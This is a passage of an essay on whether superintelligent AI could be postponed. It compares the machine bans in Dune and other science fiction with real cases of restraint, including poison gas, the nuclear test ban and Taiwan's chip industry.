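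The novel's ban on machines rests on scripture, with no inspectors or licensing agency to enforce it. In an appendix, Herbert explains that after the Jihad the leaders of the main religions met to remove the causes of religious war, and that their delegates worked for seven years on a common text, the Orange Catholic Bible. The project was unpopular at first. Riots killed some eighty million people while the delegates were at work, and mobs lynched eighteen of the delegates within two months of publication. But the book eventually spread through nearly every faith and carried the commandment with it, so the rule belonged to no single state and none could repeal it.

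Even people who don't seem to believe in the taboo obey it. In *Dune notes*, the writer Gwern Branwen wonders why the Bene Gesserit, an order of women who cynically invent religions for others, never use thinking machines themselves. He can find only irrational reasons left over from the Jihad. This may be a hole in the plot, but it may also be a fair picture of how a very old taboo works, since few people ask what an inherited rule is for.

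### Trained minds in place of computers

People had to take over the computers' work. "The Great Revolt took away a crutch," a Bene Gesserit elder tells the young hero, Paul Atreides, and schools were founded to train human talents. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* describes the results as a new science of the subjective, in which people learn to trust their own awareness over external instruments.

Three kinds of specialist matter most. Mentats are human computers who store vast amounts of data and calculate probabilities. The Bene Gesserit train to control their bodies and read other people's intentions from tiny signs, skills they use in politics. The navigators of the Spacing Guild steer ships safely between the stars using higher mathematics and the drug melange, or spice, which lets them see a little way into the future.

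All this is intelligence amplification with hardly any technology, and it doesn't free people from dependence. The Guild can't navigate without the spice, which comes from a single planet, and everyone else needs the Guild to travel. The ban also leaves open the biological route to superhuman intelligence, which brings the empire something rather like a singularity. The Bene Gesserit have spent many generations breeding for a "super-Mentat" with powers of prophecy. The programme produces Paul a generation early and outside their control. He seizes the throne, and his followers are about to begin a holy war that he has foreseen and can't prevent.

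### What the revolt was against

In Herbert's own novels, the Jihad is a revolt against relying on machines to think, though many people now remember it as a war against murderous robots. The elder tells Paul that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Paul's son Leto II, who carries the memories of his ancestors, explains that the target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines", because people had let machines make judgments they should have made themselves.

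*Dune notes* argues for this reading in detail. The most telling passage is about Paul's sister Alia, who also has ancestral memories. She longs to replace her human adviser with a compliant machine, because "You could never distrust a machine". Nobody who remembered machines slaughtering humanity would think that. The commandment also supports this reading, because it forbids even obedient thinking machines. If the trouble had been rebellious robots, a ban on autonomous ones would have been enough.

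Herbert expressed the same view in other writings. O'Reilly quotes a 1968 newspaper article in which Herbert imagined a revolt at the turn of the century, after the authorities had used computer records to persecute people with unpopular opinions. In a later handbook on home computers, Herbert wrote that the idea of computer intelligence one day defeating human intelligence made good drama but "ain't gonna happen".

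The case isn't conclusive, because Herbert's glossary mentions conscious robots. In *God Emperor of Dune*, a character also has a vision of machines hunting the last humans in their burrows, but it shows a possible future that Leto is trying to prevent, not a memory of the Jihad.

One of two other versions comes from *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), a companion volume compiled by the scholar Willis McNelly, which gives the movement a leader called Jehanne Butler. According to the extracts in Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book* (2026), the Jihad had no aim beyond smashing computers once she was gone, and it dwindled as it ran out of targets. One entry adds that the Bene Gesserit sponsored the campaign and that it removed a rival to their own power over the future. A similar suspicion is useful for any ban, because its supporters may include people whom the technology would have replaced.

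The robot war comes from *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), a prequel by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson. A computer called Omnius rules most of humanity, and the revolt begins when a robot murders Serena Butler's small son. Even in this version, the first conquerors are twenty humans, who exploit a complacent civilisation's reliance on machines and then lose control to an artificial intelligence they made. McNelly said that he and Frank Herbert had planned a different prequel, along the lines of the *Encyclopedia*, but Herbert died before they could write it.

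The two stories justify different bans. After a war with Omnius, people would mainly want machines that can't rebel, so solving Good's problem of control would satisfy them. After the revolt in Frank Herbert's novels, people would still reject a perfectly obedient machine, because its owner could use it to rule and its users would stop thinking.

### Evasion and the social price

The ban is not fully obeyed. Two planets, Ix and Richese, escaped the worst of the Jihad and remain the centres of machine-making, and in the later novels the Ixians build devices in the image of the mind. Their customers include the emperor, Leto II. In an exchange that readers quote in the forum thread *Things we do without thinking*, a young woman accuses him of defying the Jihad with an Ixian machine of his own. Leto, who evidently considers himself an exception, replies that such machines increase the number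 of things people can do without thinking, and that this is the danger.

Keeping the rule does the empire considerable harm. *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune* (DiTommaso, 1992) traces most of the empire's structure back to the Jihad, which brought technological development to a codified halt. Training replaced machines as the source of advantage, and the quality of a person's training depended on rank. The result is a feudal order whose motto is "a place for every man and every man in his place". A labourer on the desert planet could probably never save enough to leave it. The Guild's monopoly on travel also gives it control over most banking and trade between planets, and the Guild helps decide who becomes emperor. DiTommaso describes the system as stagnant and as dangerous to the species, because it divides humanity into groups that hardly mix.

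The link between the ban and the hierarchy is plausible, even if Herbert needed an excuse to put swords and dukes in his story. When only trained people can do what cheap machines used to do, whoever controls the training has a great deal of power. The return of hand-to-hand combat owes as much to force fields that stop bullets as to the Jihad.

### The two bans compared

| | *Erewhon* | *Dune* |
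|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | Machines less than 271 years old, and all new inventions | Machines that imitate a human mind |
| What people keep | Older and simpler devices | Starships, weapons, force fields |
| Who enforces it | The law, backed by general agreement | Shared scripture and custom |
| How long it has held | 400 or 500 years | More than 10,000 years |
| Who evades it | Almost nobody | The Ixians and their customers |
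| What it costs | Misery, a war that halves the population, no progress | Two generations of chaos, rigid ranks, monopolies |

Butler's ban is clear but far too broad. Herbert's is narrower but vague, because "in the likeness of a human mind" could mean a conscious robot or a pocket calculator. Experts still disagree about the wording ten thousand years later, and the elder who tests Paul thinks the verse should have said "counterfeit". Butler's rule also forbids improving machines, while Herbert's forbids only one kind of result and lets people get as close to it as they dare, as the Ixians do.

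Neither novel really answers Vinge's competition argument. Butler removed the competitors by having some massacred and the rest shut out by a mountain range. Herbert's noble houses are constantly at war and would gain a great deal from computers, so he had to assume that nearly all of them fear breaking the taboo more than they want to win. That might happen after a long and terrible crusade, but it is the very thing Vinge doubted.

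### The phrase today

"Butlerian Jihad" has become common shorthand for a revolt against AI, and the *Dune* films have helped. *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* (2026), a column in the *Philippine Daily Inquirer*, used the trailer for the third film, due in December 2026, to explain why the story has no AI in it. The elder's remark about men with machines, which was circulating again on social media, prompted Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI*. The article's reading, which is close to Herbert's, is that people in the story feared AI less than they feared those who designed and controlled it.

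Some writers use "Butlerian Jihad" as a forecast. The teacher and essayist Nate Bowling, in *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and Our Own*, is surprised that Herbert set the revolt so far in the future, and expects an uprising much sooner. He evidently wants one without expecting a singularity, since he doesn't believe that AI can do everything a human can. He objects that investors and the US government are tying the whole economy to AI.

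Others use the Butlerian Jihad as a warning about the opponents of AI. James Poulos's book *Human, Forever* led some readers to assume that he wanted a real-life Jihad. He rejects the idea in Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* and applies the label to talk of air strikes on data centres. He is presumably thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international agreement. The comparison is loose, because Yudkowsky wanted governments to enforce a treaty for fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas Herbert described a mass religious movement against machines that mostly obeyed their owners.

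Ali (2025) takes the religious half of the phrase more seriously. In *A Butlerian Hauntology*, published in the journal *ReOrient*, he traces the origins of Herbert's idea and considers whether it could help motivate a response to AI from within cultures shaped by Islam. This religious reading is closer to how the ban works in *Dune*, where a shared faith keeps it in force long after the fighting has ended.

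## Restraint after war in later fiction

In *Dune*, a shared faith keeps people from building thinking machines. In other writers' stories, mobs, cloisters, courts or a world government prevent it after a catastrophe. The catastrophe usually happened long before the story opens. Brians, who studied nuclear war in fiction, notes that most of the well-known science fiction on the subject is set in the distant future, long after the war.

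Superintelligent machines hardly appear in these stories, where the dangerous technologies are mostly nuclear weapons, altered genes and force fields. But the authors still had to decide who would enforce the restraint and what the enforcers would fail to stop, and any real plan for delay has to address the same questions.

### Destroying the knowledge

Walter M. Miller Jr. served in a bomber crew that helped destroy the monastery of Monte Cassino in the Second World War. His novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959) follows an abbey in the American desert through the eighteen centuries after a nuclear war. The survivors blamed learning for the war. Mobs burned the books and killed the scientists, then other educated people, and eventually almost anyone who could read. They called this the Simplification and proudly called themselves simpletons.

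Isaac Leibowitz, an electrical engineer who had worked for the United States military, founded a monastic order to smuggle books to safety and memorize them. A mob killed him, but his monks went on copying for centuries without understanding what they copied. One of them spends fifteen years on a gilded copy of a circuit diagram. About twelve hundred years after the war, another monk builds a treadmill generator and an electric lamp, partly from the theories of a scholar, Thon Taddeo, who then comes to study the archive. Six hundred years later there are starships, two rival superpowers and a second nuclear war. As that war begins, some of the monks leave for the space colonies with the archive.

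In Chalmers's terms, the mobs removed the means of building dangerous things but left no lasting motive not to build them. Their rage ended when they died, and they set up no law or inspectorate to replace it. The delay was very long, but nobody used it to learn how to live with nuclear weapons, so a similar war eventually came.

The abbot of Taddeo's day considers attaching a condition to the knowledge, because he worries about what Taddeo's patron, a ruler bent on conquest, will do with it. Taddeo replies that anyone who withholds wisdom until the world is wise will withhold it for ever. His objection is a serious one for any postponement that ends only when people are ready, since they may need some experience of a technology to become ready for it. But the abbot's worry is also reasonable, because the patron does go to war.

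### Locking up the scholars

Neal Stephenson's *Anathem* (2008) also has cloistered scholars who look after knowledge, but their walls are meant to keep it in. The novel is set on a planet much like Earth, nearly 3,700 years after a period of war and genocide called the Terrible Events, which the planet's people can no longer describe precisely. After the Terrible Events, the rulers moved scientists, mathematicians and philosophers into walled communities called concents. Members normally meet outsiders only when the gates open, every 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 years depending on their group. They can think about whatever they like but have very little equipment.

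Even so, the scholars kept inventing things. They learned to make matter with new properties, and later to rewrite genes. Each time, the outside world eventually became afraid, sacked the concents and tightened the rules. The scholars lost most of their work on new matter, then genetic engineering and their computers, which a separate caste now runs. They were left with little more than their own minds, and a third sack followed when some of them seemed to be doing something alarming with their minds alone. The rules still allow a few old inventions, including the scholars' clothes, which are made of the new matter.

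Outside the concents, people drive cars and use something like smartphones, much as their ancestors did thousands of years earlier. The explanation is that nearly everyone curious enough to change things has gone into a concent. This explanation seems weak, since an army or a car company would gain a lot from doing its own research, and Stephenson says little about what stops them.

The arrangement ends when a starship arrives from another universe, carrying a crew with far more advanced technology than the planet has. The authorities have to call the scholars out of isolation, and the planet survives partly because the most isolated of them had secretly kept some forbidden abilities. Afterwards the scholars are free to live among everyone else.

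The rulers had dealt with every rival on their own planet, but they still faced Vinge's "someone else", in this case visitors from another universe. If the scholars had obeyed the rules perfectly, nobody could have defended the planet. Visits from other universes are hardly worth planning for, but on Earth the "someone else" could be another country.

### Forbidding better humans

In the *Star Trek* episode "Space Seed" (1967), a starship's crew revive Khan Noonien Singh, one of a group of selectively bred "supermen" who seized power in dozens of countries in the 1990s. Khan ruled more than a quarter of the planet before he lost power in the Eugenics Wars. Spock, the ship's science officer, explains what went wrong by saying that "superior ability breeds superior ambition." In later episodes, the supermen are products of genetic engineering and the wars take place in the twenty-first century.

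By the 2370s, when the series *Deep Space Nine* is set, the United Federation of Planets still forbids genetic enhancement, though doctors may repair serious birth defects. The ban restricts intelligence amplification but not machine intelligence. A 1997 episode reveals that Julian Bashir, a doctor in Starfleet, the Federation's space service, was illegally enhanced as a child. He had been falling behind at school, so his parents took him to another planet where they could buy the treatment. The law bars enhanced people from Starfleet and from practising medicine, and he has hidden his enhancement throughout his career. His father accepts two years in prison so that Bashir can stay in Starfleet.

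The pressure in this case comes from parents who don't want their child to lose out, not from a rival power. The penalty falls largely on the children, who never chose the treatment. It gives them a strong reason to hide, though a government worried about another Khan would presumably want to know who they are.

The same Federation lets an android, Data, serve as a Starfleet officer, although he calculates far faster than any human. The prequel series *Enterprise* connects the two policies in a 2004 story, in which the geneticist Arik Soong raises a group of enhanced humans who turn violent. He gives up on them and considers artificial life instead, and one of his descendants builds Data. A ban on one route to greater intelligence has pushed Soong towards another, as one would expect from Vinge's list of four routes.

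The writers then had to keep the machines from dominating the story. Data's maker dies without passing on his methods. When Data builds a daughter in a 1990 episode, her artificial brain soon fails, so the process Good described, in which machines build better machines, stops at the first step.

In *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), the Federation bans synthetic people after some of them devastate Mars. It lifts the ban fourteen years later, when it learns that a secret society from a rival empire had arranged the attack to get synthetic life banned. Policy based on a disaster can be misguided if nobody has established who caused it.

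### A monopoly on force

In Vinge's *The Peace War* (1984), the conditions for technological restraint are about as favorable as they could be. In 1997, scientists at a California laboratory invent a device that can enclose anything in a "bobble", a mirrored sphere that nothing can penetrate. The laboratory's administrators use it to enclose the world's weapons and military bases, and occasionally whole cities. After a short war, they rule the planet as the Peace Authority. No army can oppose them, which ends the military competition that Vinge would cite in 1993 as an obstacle to restraint. They outlaw technological progress to protect their monopoly, and by 2048 most people live roughly as they would have in the nineteenth century.

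The ban fails anyway. The Authority watches for large power supplies, because its own device needs one, but it does not watch small electronics closely enough. Underground inventors called Tinkers have got far ahead of it in computing. One of the bobble's original inventors, who is on their side, works out how to make bobbles with much less power by using much more computation. The Authority's opponents thus substitute computation for the input it controls, much as extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power in Cotra's formula.

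The Authority doesn't understand its own weapon, the bobble. Jo Walton's *Murder in deep time* (2009) describes the novel as about the process of understanding bobbles, which people had previously used mainly to control the planet. Time stops inside a bobble, but everyone assumes that the people inside have suffocated. The early bobbles burst after about fifty years, releasing enemy forces that the Authority thought it had disposed of. The first to return is the crew of a military spaceplane. The Tinkers' rebellion then overthrows the Authority.

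How convincing this is depends on where new technology comes from. In Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, Noah Smith calls the novel's picture of progress "very 1980s" because talented people in garages produce new technology whatever the bureaucrats do. He contrasts it with Vinge's later novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, in which brilliant inventors depend on military funding. A ban would be much easier to enforce on a few projects that need enormous budgets, since nobody can watch every clever person with a small machine.

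| | Catastrophe | What is off limits | Enforcer | What gets through | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Canticle for Leibowitz* | Nuclear war | Learning of any kind | Mobs | The monks' archive | Learning revives after about 1,200 years |
| *Anathem* | The Terrible Events | Most tools and outside contact, for scholars | The rulers outside | Abilities that some scholars hide | Visitors arrive after nearly 3,700 years |
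| *Star Trek* | The Eugenics Wars | Genetic enhancement | Courts and employers | Treatment on other planets | Still in force in the 2370s |
| *The Peace War* | A short war, won with bobbles | Technological progress | A world government | The Tinkers' electronics | A rebellion succeeds after 51 years |

### Singularity or extinction?

Once the Authority has fallen, progress resumes. In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people have long used bobbles for one-way trips into the future. Those whose bobbles burst after a certain date in the twenty-third century find the Earth empty. Yelén and Marta Korolev, a couple, spend fifty million years, mostly inside bobbles, gathering the survivors. They want enough people to restart civilisation and eventually reach a singularity of their own. For genetic variety they need about a hundred members of the old Peace Authority, who are still inside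 a bobble.

Somebody then tampers with the Korolevs' computers so that Marta is left outside when everyone else jumps ahead. She lives out her life alone on the empty planet, and a detective, Wil Brierson, has to find out who stranded her. As he questions the suspects, he hears what each thinks happened to the human race.

The survivors' theories include nuclear war, ecological collapse and an alien attack, as Stephens recounts. One character rejects them all because of how fast things were changing at the end. People could raise human intelligence itself by 2200, and by the middle of that century they could probably achieve any goal they could state consistently. Fifty years later they would still have had goals, but not ones the survivors could understand. The character concludes that "to call that time 'the Extinction' is absurd" and that it was a singularity.

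The survivors' equipment supports part of this. Those who left late have private arsenals larger than those of whole twentieth-century countries, and even among them, those who left slightly later have much better technology. But such arsenals also make it easier to believe that people destroyed themselves. Della Lu, a former agent of the Authority, has lived for nine thousand years and spent most of them exploring the galaxy alone. She found that intelligent life is extremely rare. She found traces of two civilisations that had vanished in much the same way as humanity, but no proof of the cause.

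Stephens thinks that Vinge dismisses every theory except the singularity. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* is more cautious and describes the singularity as implied. The caution seems right, because an empty planet would look much the same whether humanity had died out or changed into something better. The difference would have mattered greatly to anyone who could have postponed the event, since delaying an extinction would have given everybody more years of life, while delaying a change for the better would only have kept people waiting. The Korolevs mean to try again without knowing which it was.

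In an afterword, Vinge admitted that a real singularity was very unlikely to make humanity vanish so cleanly. He compared the disappearance to the silence of the sky, the puzzle, usually called Fermi's paradox, of why nobody has heard from other intelligent life if it is common. He later told the magazine Strange Horizons that wondering about the singularity in our future was like wondering about Fermi's paradox, with time in place of space. In Wired's *Singular Visionary* (1995), he gave two traditional answers to the paradox: civilisations might exterminate themselves, or they might become so strange that nobody can interact with them. The survivors in the novel argue over nearly the same two answers. Vinge had come to give strangeness much more weight because he could see people "becoming weird" before his eyes.

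### The novels and the talk of 1993

Vinge's *Omni* article, listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first published attempt at the subject, came out before either novel. *The Peace War* can therefore be read as an early test of the competition argument, under conditions that ought to favour the ban. It goes further than the talk because the Authority fails even though it has no sizeable rival.

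The dates in the novels make the ban look more effective than the plot does. In the talk, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by about 2030, but in the novels the singularity (if it was one) comes only in the twenty-third century. Vinge may only have wanted room for characters from many different decades. Still, in his fictional history, a ban that lasted 51 years seems to have contributed to a delay of about two centuries.

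*Marooned in Realtime* also anticipates a distinction that Vinge drew in comments he added to the talk in 2003, between a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff", in which it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff would leave much more room for planning and careful experiment. The novel's version is soft, since about a lifetime passes between the first improvements to human intelligence and the goals that nobody else could understand. It also starts with people improving themselves, and in 1993 Vinge named humans becoming their own successors as part of the best outcome he could ask for, though the characters who missed the transition still can't tell whether it went well.

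### The wall across the future

Bans and disasters like these let novelists write about a distant future that people can still imagine. Vinge said in 1993 that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once put the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future, and even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall. The magazine Reason quotes him as saying that what lies there is "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

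Novelists can hardly write convincing characters far more intelligent than themselves. Vinge remarked in 2003 that science-fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes several. Some authors show the singularity through animals, or through people it has passed by. Others end the story just before it or begin long afterwards. *Marooned in Realtime* uses bobbles to skip the event and shows only the gap it left.

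A lasting ban, or a war that destroys most technology, can explain why a fictional future has had no singularity. Vinge used a different explanation in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where minds in a large region of the galaxy can't rise above a certain level of intelligence. Smith notes that this let Vinge write fairly traditional space adventure without ignoring the singularity. Vinge told Strange Horizons that he found it hard to imagine a plausible civilisation that had spread between the stars but had not yet had a singularity.

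In Reactor's *The Singularity Problem and Non-Problem* (2008), Walton, who writes science fiction, complained that other writers were "tiptoeing around" the singularity, an idea she considered obviously silly. She argued that a technology improves quickly and then reaches a plateau. For example, aircraft were supersonic by 1950, but passengers in 2008 still travelled only slightly faster than in 1950. If she is right, a stable future needs no ban. Her other example, that computers had improved only incrementally since 1987, is less convincing now.

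### Why the stability proves little

An author who wants recognisable people in the year 5000 may use a ban to explain why no superintelligence has replaced them. The story then requires the ban to have held. A lasting ban is about equally likely to appear in such a novel whether real bans tend to last for millennia or collapse within a decade, so its appearance is little or no evidence that real bans last.

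An author can make a ban last any length of time, but maintaining one for as long as these would be extremely demanding in reality. If a ban has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 60 percent chance of lasting 51 years, like the Peace Authority's, and about a 2 percent chance of lasting four centuries. Its chance of lasting 3,700 years is less than one in ten quadrillion. For even odds of lasting that long, its yearly risk of failure would have to be below about 1 in 5,300. Neither Stephenson nor Herbert had to explain how any government could be so reliable.

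Fiction has the opposite bias when the ban is part of the plot. In *The Peace War*, Vinge needed heroes who could win, so he gave the Tinkers a boy who is a mathematical genius and one of the weapon's inventors, and he made the bobbles burst just as the story begins. A novel in which the police caught the Tinkers and the Authority ruled for another thousand years might be just as plausible, but fewer people would want to read it. Bans tend to last when they are part of a story's background and fail when they are central to its plot, so *The Peace War* is no better evidence for the competition argument than *Anathem* is for restraint.

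Stephenson's ban is more believable than one that never fails, because the scholars repeatedly break its limits and the rulers repair it each time. The rulers can do this because they are still able to sack the concents after the scholars develop new matter or alter genes. If a ban on building a superintelligence failed, nobody might be able to restore it.

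## What wars and disasters have done to dangerous technologies

In most of those novels, a single war both wrecks the technology and makes people afraid of it. In reality, either can happen without the other. A missile strike on a chip factory would delay AI even if everybody still wanted it, while an alarming accident might lead governments to forbid AI even though every factory was still running. In Chalmers's terms, the strike is a situational defeater and the accident is a motivational one. The difference matters later because people who have lost their factories usually try to rebuild them.

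### Where the chips come from

AI depends heavily on Taiwan and on one company there. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that factories in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips that AI needs. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports that TSMC's share of all contract chip-making, including older designs, rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025, and that Samsung came second with about a tenth of TSMC's sales. Only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, according to another Stimson Center analysis.

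Advanced chipmaking has become slightly less concentrated in Taiwan. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights, in its *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), did not expect TSMC's first until the third quarter. TSMC has also raised its planned US investment to $265 billion, for 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The US government wants domestic production to meet 40 percent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term, but Taiwan has called such a shift impossible. A third Stimson Center analysis forecasts that most advanced chips will keep coming from Taiwan for the foreseeable future because the suppliers and skilled workers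 are there.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract factories elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years looks optimistic, because TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory in May 2020 to volume production there in late 2024, in peacetime and with its own engineers. After a war, some of those engineers might be dead or unable to leave Taiwan.

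Losing three years' worth of new chips could delay AI by less than three years. The chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep working, and researchers could keep improving their methods. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the world's AI computing power normally doubles and better methods triple what each chip can do. Capability, in Cotra's simple sense of compute multiplied by methods, then grows sixfold a year. Without new chips it would still grow threefold a year, or 27 times in three years. That much growth would normally take about 22 months, so the delay would be about 14 months. The real delay would be longer, since old chips wear out and researchers need chips to test new methods. A wider war would also take away electricity and people.

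### A delay that nobody uses

A war that destroyed chip factories would delay advanced AI, but it wouldn't make the next attempt to build it any safer. Researchers who study how to control AI need the same chips as other AI researchers and often work for the same companies, so the war would set them back too. When the factories reopened, developers would combine the new chips with methods improved over several years, and AI capabilities might rise faster than before the war.

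War could also make it harder for governments to cooperate. In the game with two rivals, A should refrain if it thinks the chance that B will refrain is above 1/(10*p*), where *p* is the risk of disaster. If A puts that chance at 60 percent, it should refrain once *p* is above about 17 percent. If a war cuts A's estimate to 10 percent, refraining is never the better choice, however dangerous the race is.

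An attack meant to stop a country from building a weapon can even strengthen its wish to build one. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor it suspected of serving a weapons programme. Iraq then began a secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the war of 1991. Historians still disagree about whether Osirak would have brought Iraq close to a bomb.

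### Vinge's futures without a singularity

In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* He still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. For the sake of argument, he supposed that nobody ever worked out how to write the necessary software, and he sketched three scenarios of what might happen instead.

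He called the bleakest of them "A Return to MADness", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War policy in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, growing environmental stress drives countries back to nuclear confrontation, and war breaks out on one "bad afternoon". The survivors return to the Stone Age and slowly die out.

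This reverses the usual order of events, because the war happens partly because there was no singularity, which might have solved the environmental problems. It is also a poor example of postponement, since nobody is left to try again. Vinge was especially worried by military planners, who he argued keep raising the amount of damage they consider acceptable while very clever people use enormous resources to make greater destruction possible. He couldn't think of another threat in which human genius was "so explicitly aimed at our own destruction".

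In "The Golden Age", the population settles at around three billion and people discover that education matters most. Vinge thought this plausible because human psychology can change within a generation. He said that people who have hope, information and ways to communicate can quickly start to behave more wisely than their elites. The third scenario, "The Wheel of Time", is a series of collapses and recoveries in which archaeologists and people who search through old software become heroes.

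Most supporters of delay want a long period in which people become better prepared. Only the golden age resembles this, and it does not result from a catastrophe. The wheel of time is closer to the novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, in which civilization rebuilds after a nuclear war and then fights another.

### Poison gas

German troops released chlorine gas near Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. By the end of the First World War, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million more. Governments had agreed in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread poisonous gas, but the Germans got around this agreement at Ypres by releasing the gas from cylinders.

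In June 1925, ten years after the gas attack at Ypres, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which forbade the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. They could still make and store such weapons, and many reserved the right to use them against anyone who used them first. Italy ratified the protocol and then used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China.

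Even so, neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, apart from a few minor incidents. Revulsion was probably part of the reason. But gas was also hard to use because it depended on the wind, and each side expected the other to retaliate.

Chemical weapons technology kept improving. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for insecticides, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, which is far deadlier than chlorine. Germany went on to make about 12,000 tonnes of it. Governments did not agree to ban possession of chemical weapons until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which also provided for inspectors.

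The Geneva Protocol is therefore a poor model for postponing a singularity. An equivalent for AI would let everyone build a superintelligence as long as nobody used it as a weapon, but the intelligence explosion Good described begins when one is built.

### Hiroshima, Cuba and the test ban

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. The horror of the bombings did not stop the technology, although the first resolution of the new United Nations, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy whose aims included eliminating atomic weapons.

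Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the US proposal to the commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards.

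Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The United States wouldn't give up its monopoly in exchange for a promise, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. The Americans also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, in the middle of the talks. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

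The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 killed very few people but had a quicker result. On 5 August 1963, less than ten months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The idea of a test ban was older than the crisis, though. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for an end to testing in 1954, after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The three governments had been negotiating since 1958, and they had suspended their tests for almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. After the crisis, the leaders already had a draft and had a stronger reason to finish it.

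They also left underground tests out of the treaty because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban. Countries can detect a test in the atmosphere from far away, but at the time it was hard to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. More than two-thirds of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty was signed, and the world's stock of warheads grew from about 30,000 in 1962 to about 70,000 in 1986.

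The treaty greatly reduced fallout and showed that enemies could keep a bargain, but it hardly slowed the development of the weapons.

### Reactors before and after the accidents

Nuclear power seems to be the clearest case of an accident stopping a technology. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and no one has traced any deaths to it, yet American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades.

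U.S. utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They ordered about 40 in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, and they later cancelled every one ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but it grew less than half as fast after the 1973 oil crisis. Construction costs were rising, and high interest rates made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that might take ten years to build.

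After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators tightened the rules for nuclear reactors, which raised costs and delayed plants under construction. A utility on Long Island spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor but never ran it commercially because local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Utilities still finished many of the other plants, and the number of operating American reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

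The explosion of a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was far more serious, and responses varied widely between countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country closed its last plants in 1990. France and Japan kept building reactors. Chernobyl's three other reactors went back into service, and one ran until December 2000. Worldwide, reactor construction had already peaked in 1976, when work began on 44 reactors. From 1988 to 2007, work began on fewer than ten a year.

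So the accidents added to a decline that had already begun for economic reasons. Reactors were also fairly easy to give up, because coal and gas could produce the same electricity. A company that gave up advanced AI in 2026 would be abandoning a product with rapidly growing demand and no obvious substitute.

### Wars that sped things up

War can also speed up the development of a dangerous technology, as it did with the atomic bomb. Two German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, less than seven years later, after spending about $2 billion and employing some 125,000 people at the peak. Without a war, governments would hardly have spent so much on a weapon that might not work.

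The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. It continued even after it was clear to Allied intelligence, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Vinge's competition argument explains why governments enter a race, but not why this one continued after the only rival had dropped out. By then the project was well under way, with its own budget and staff, and the war with Japan was still going on.

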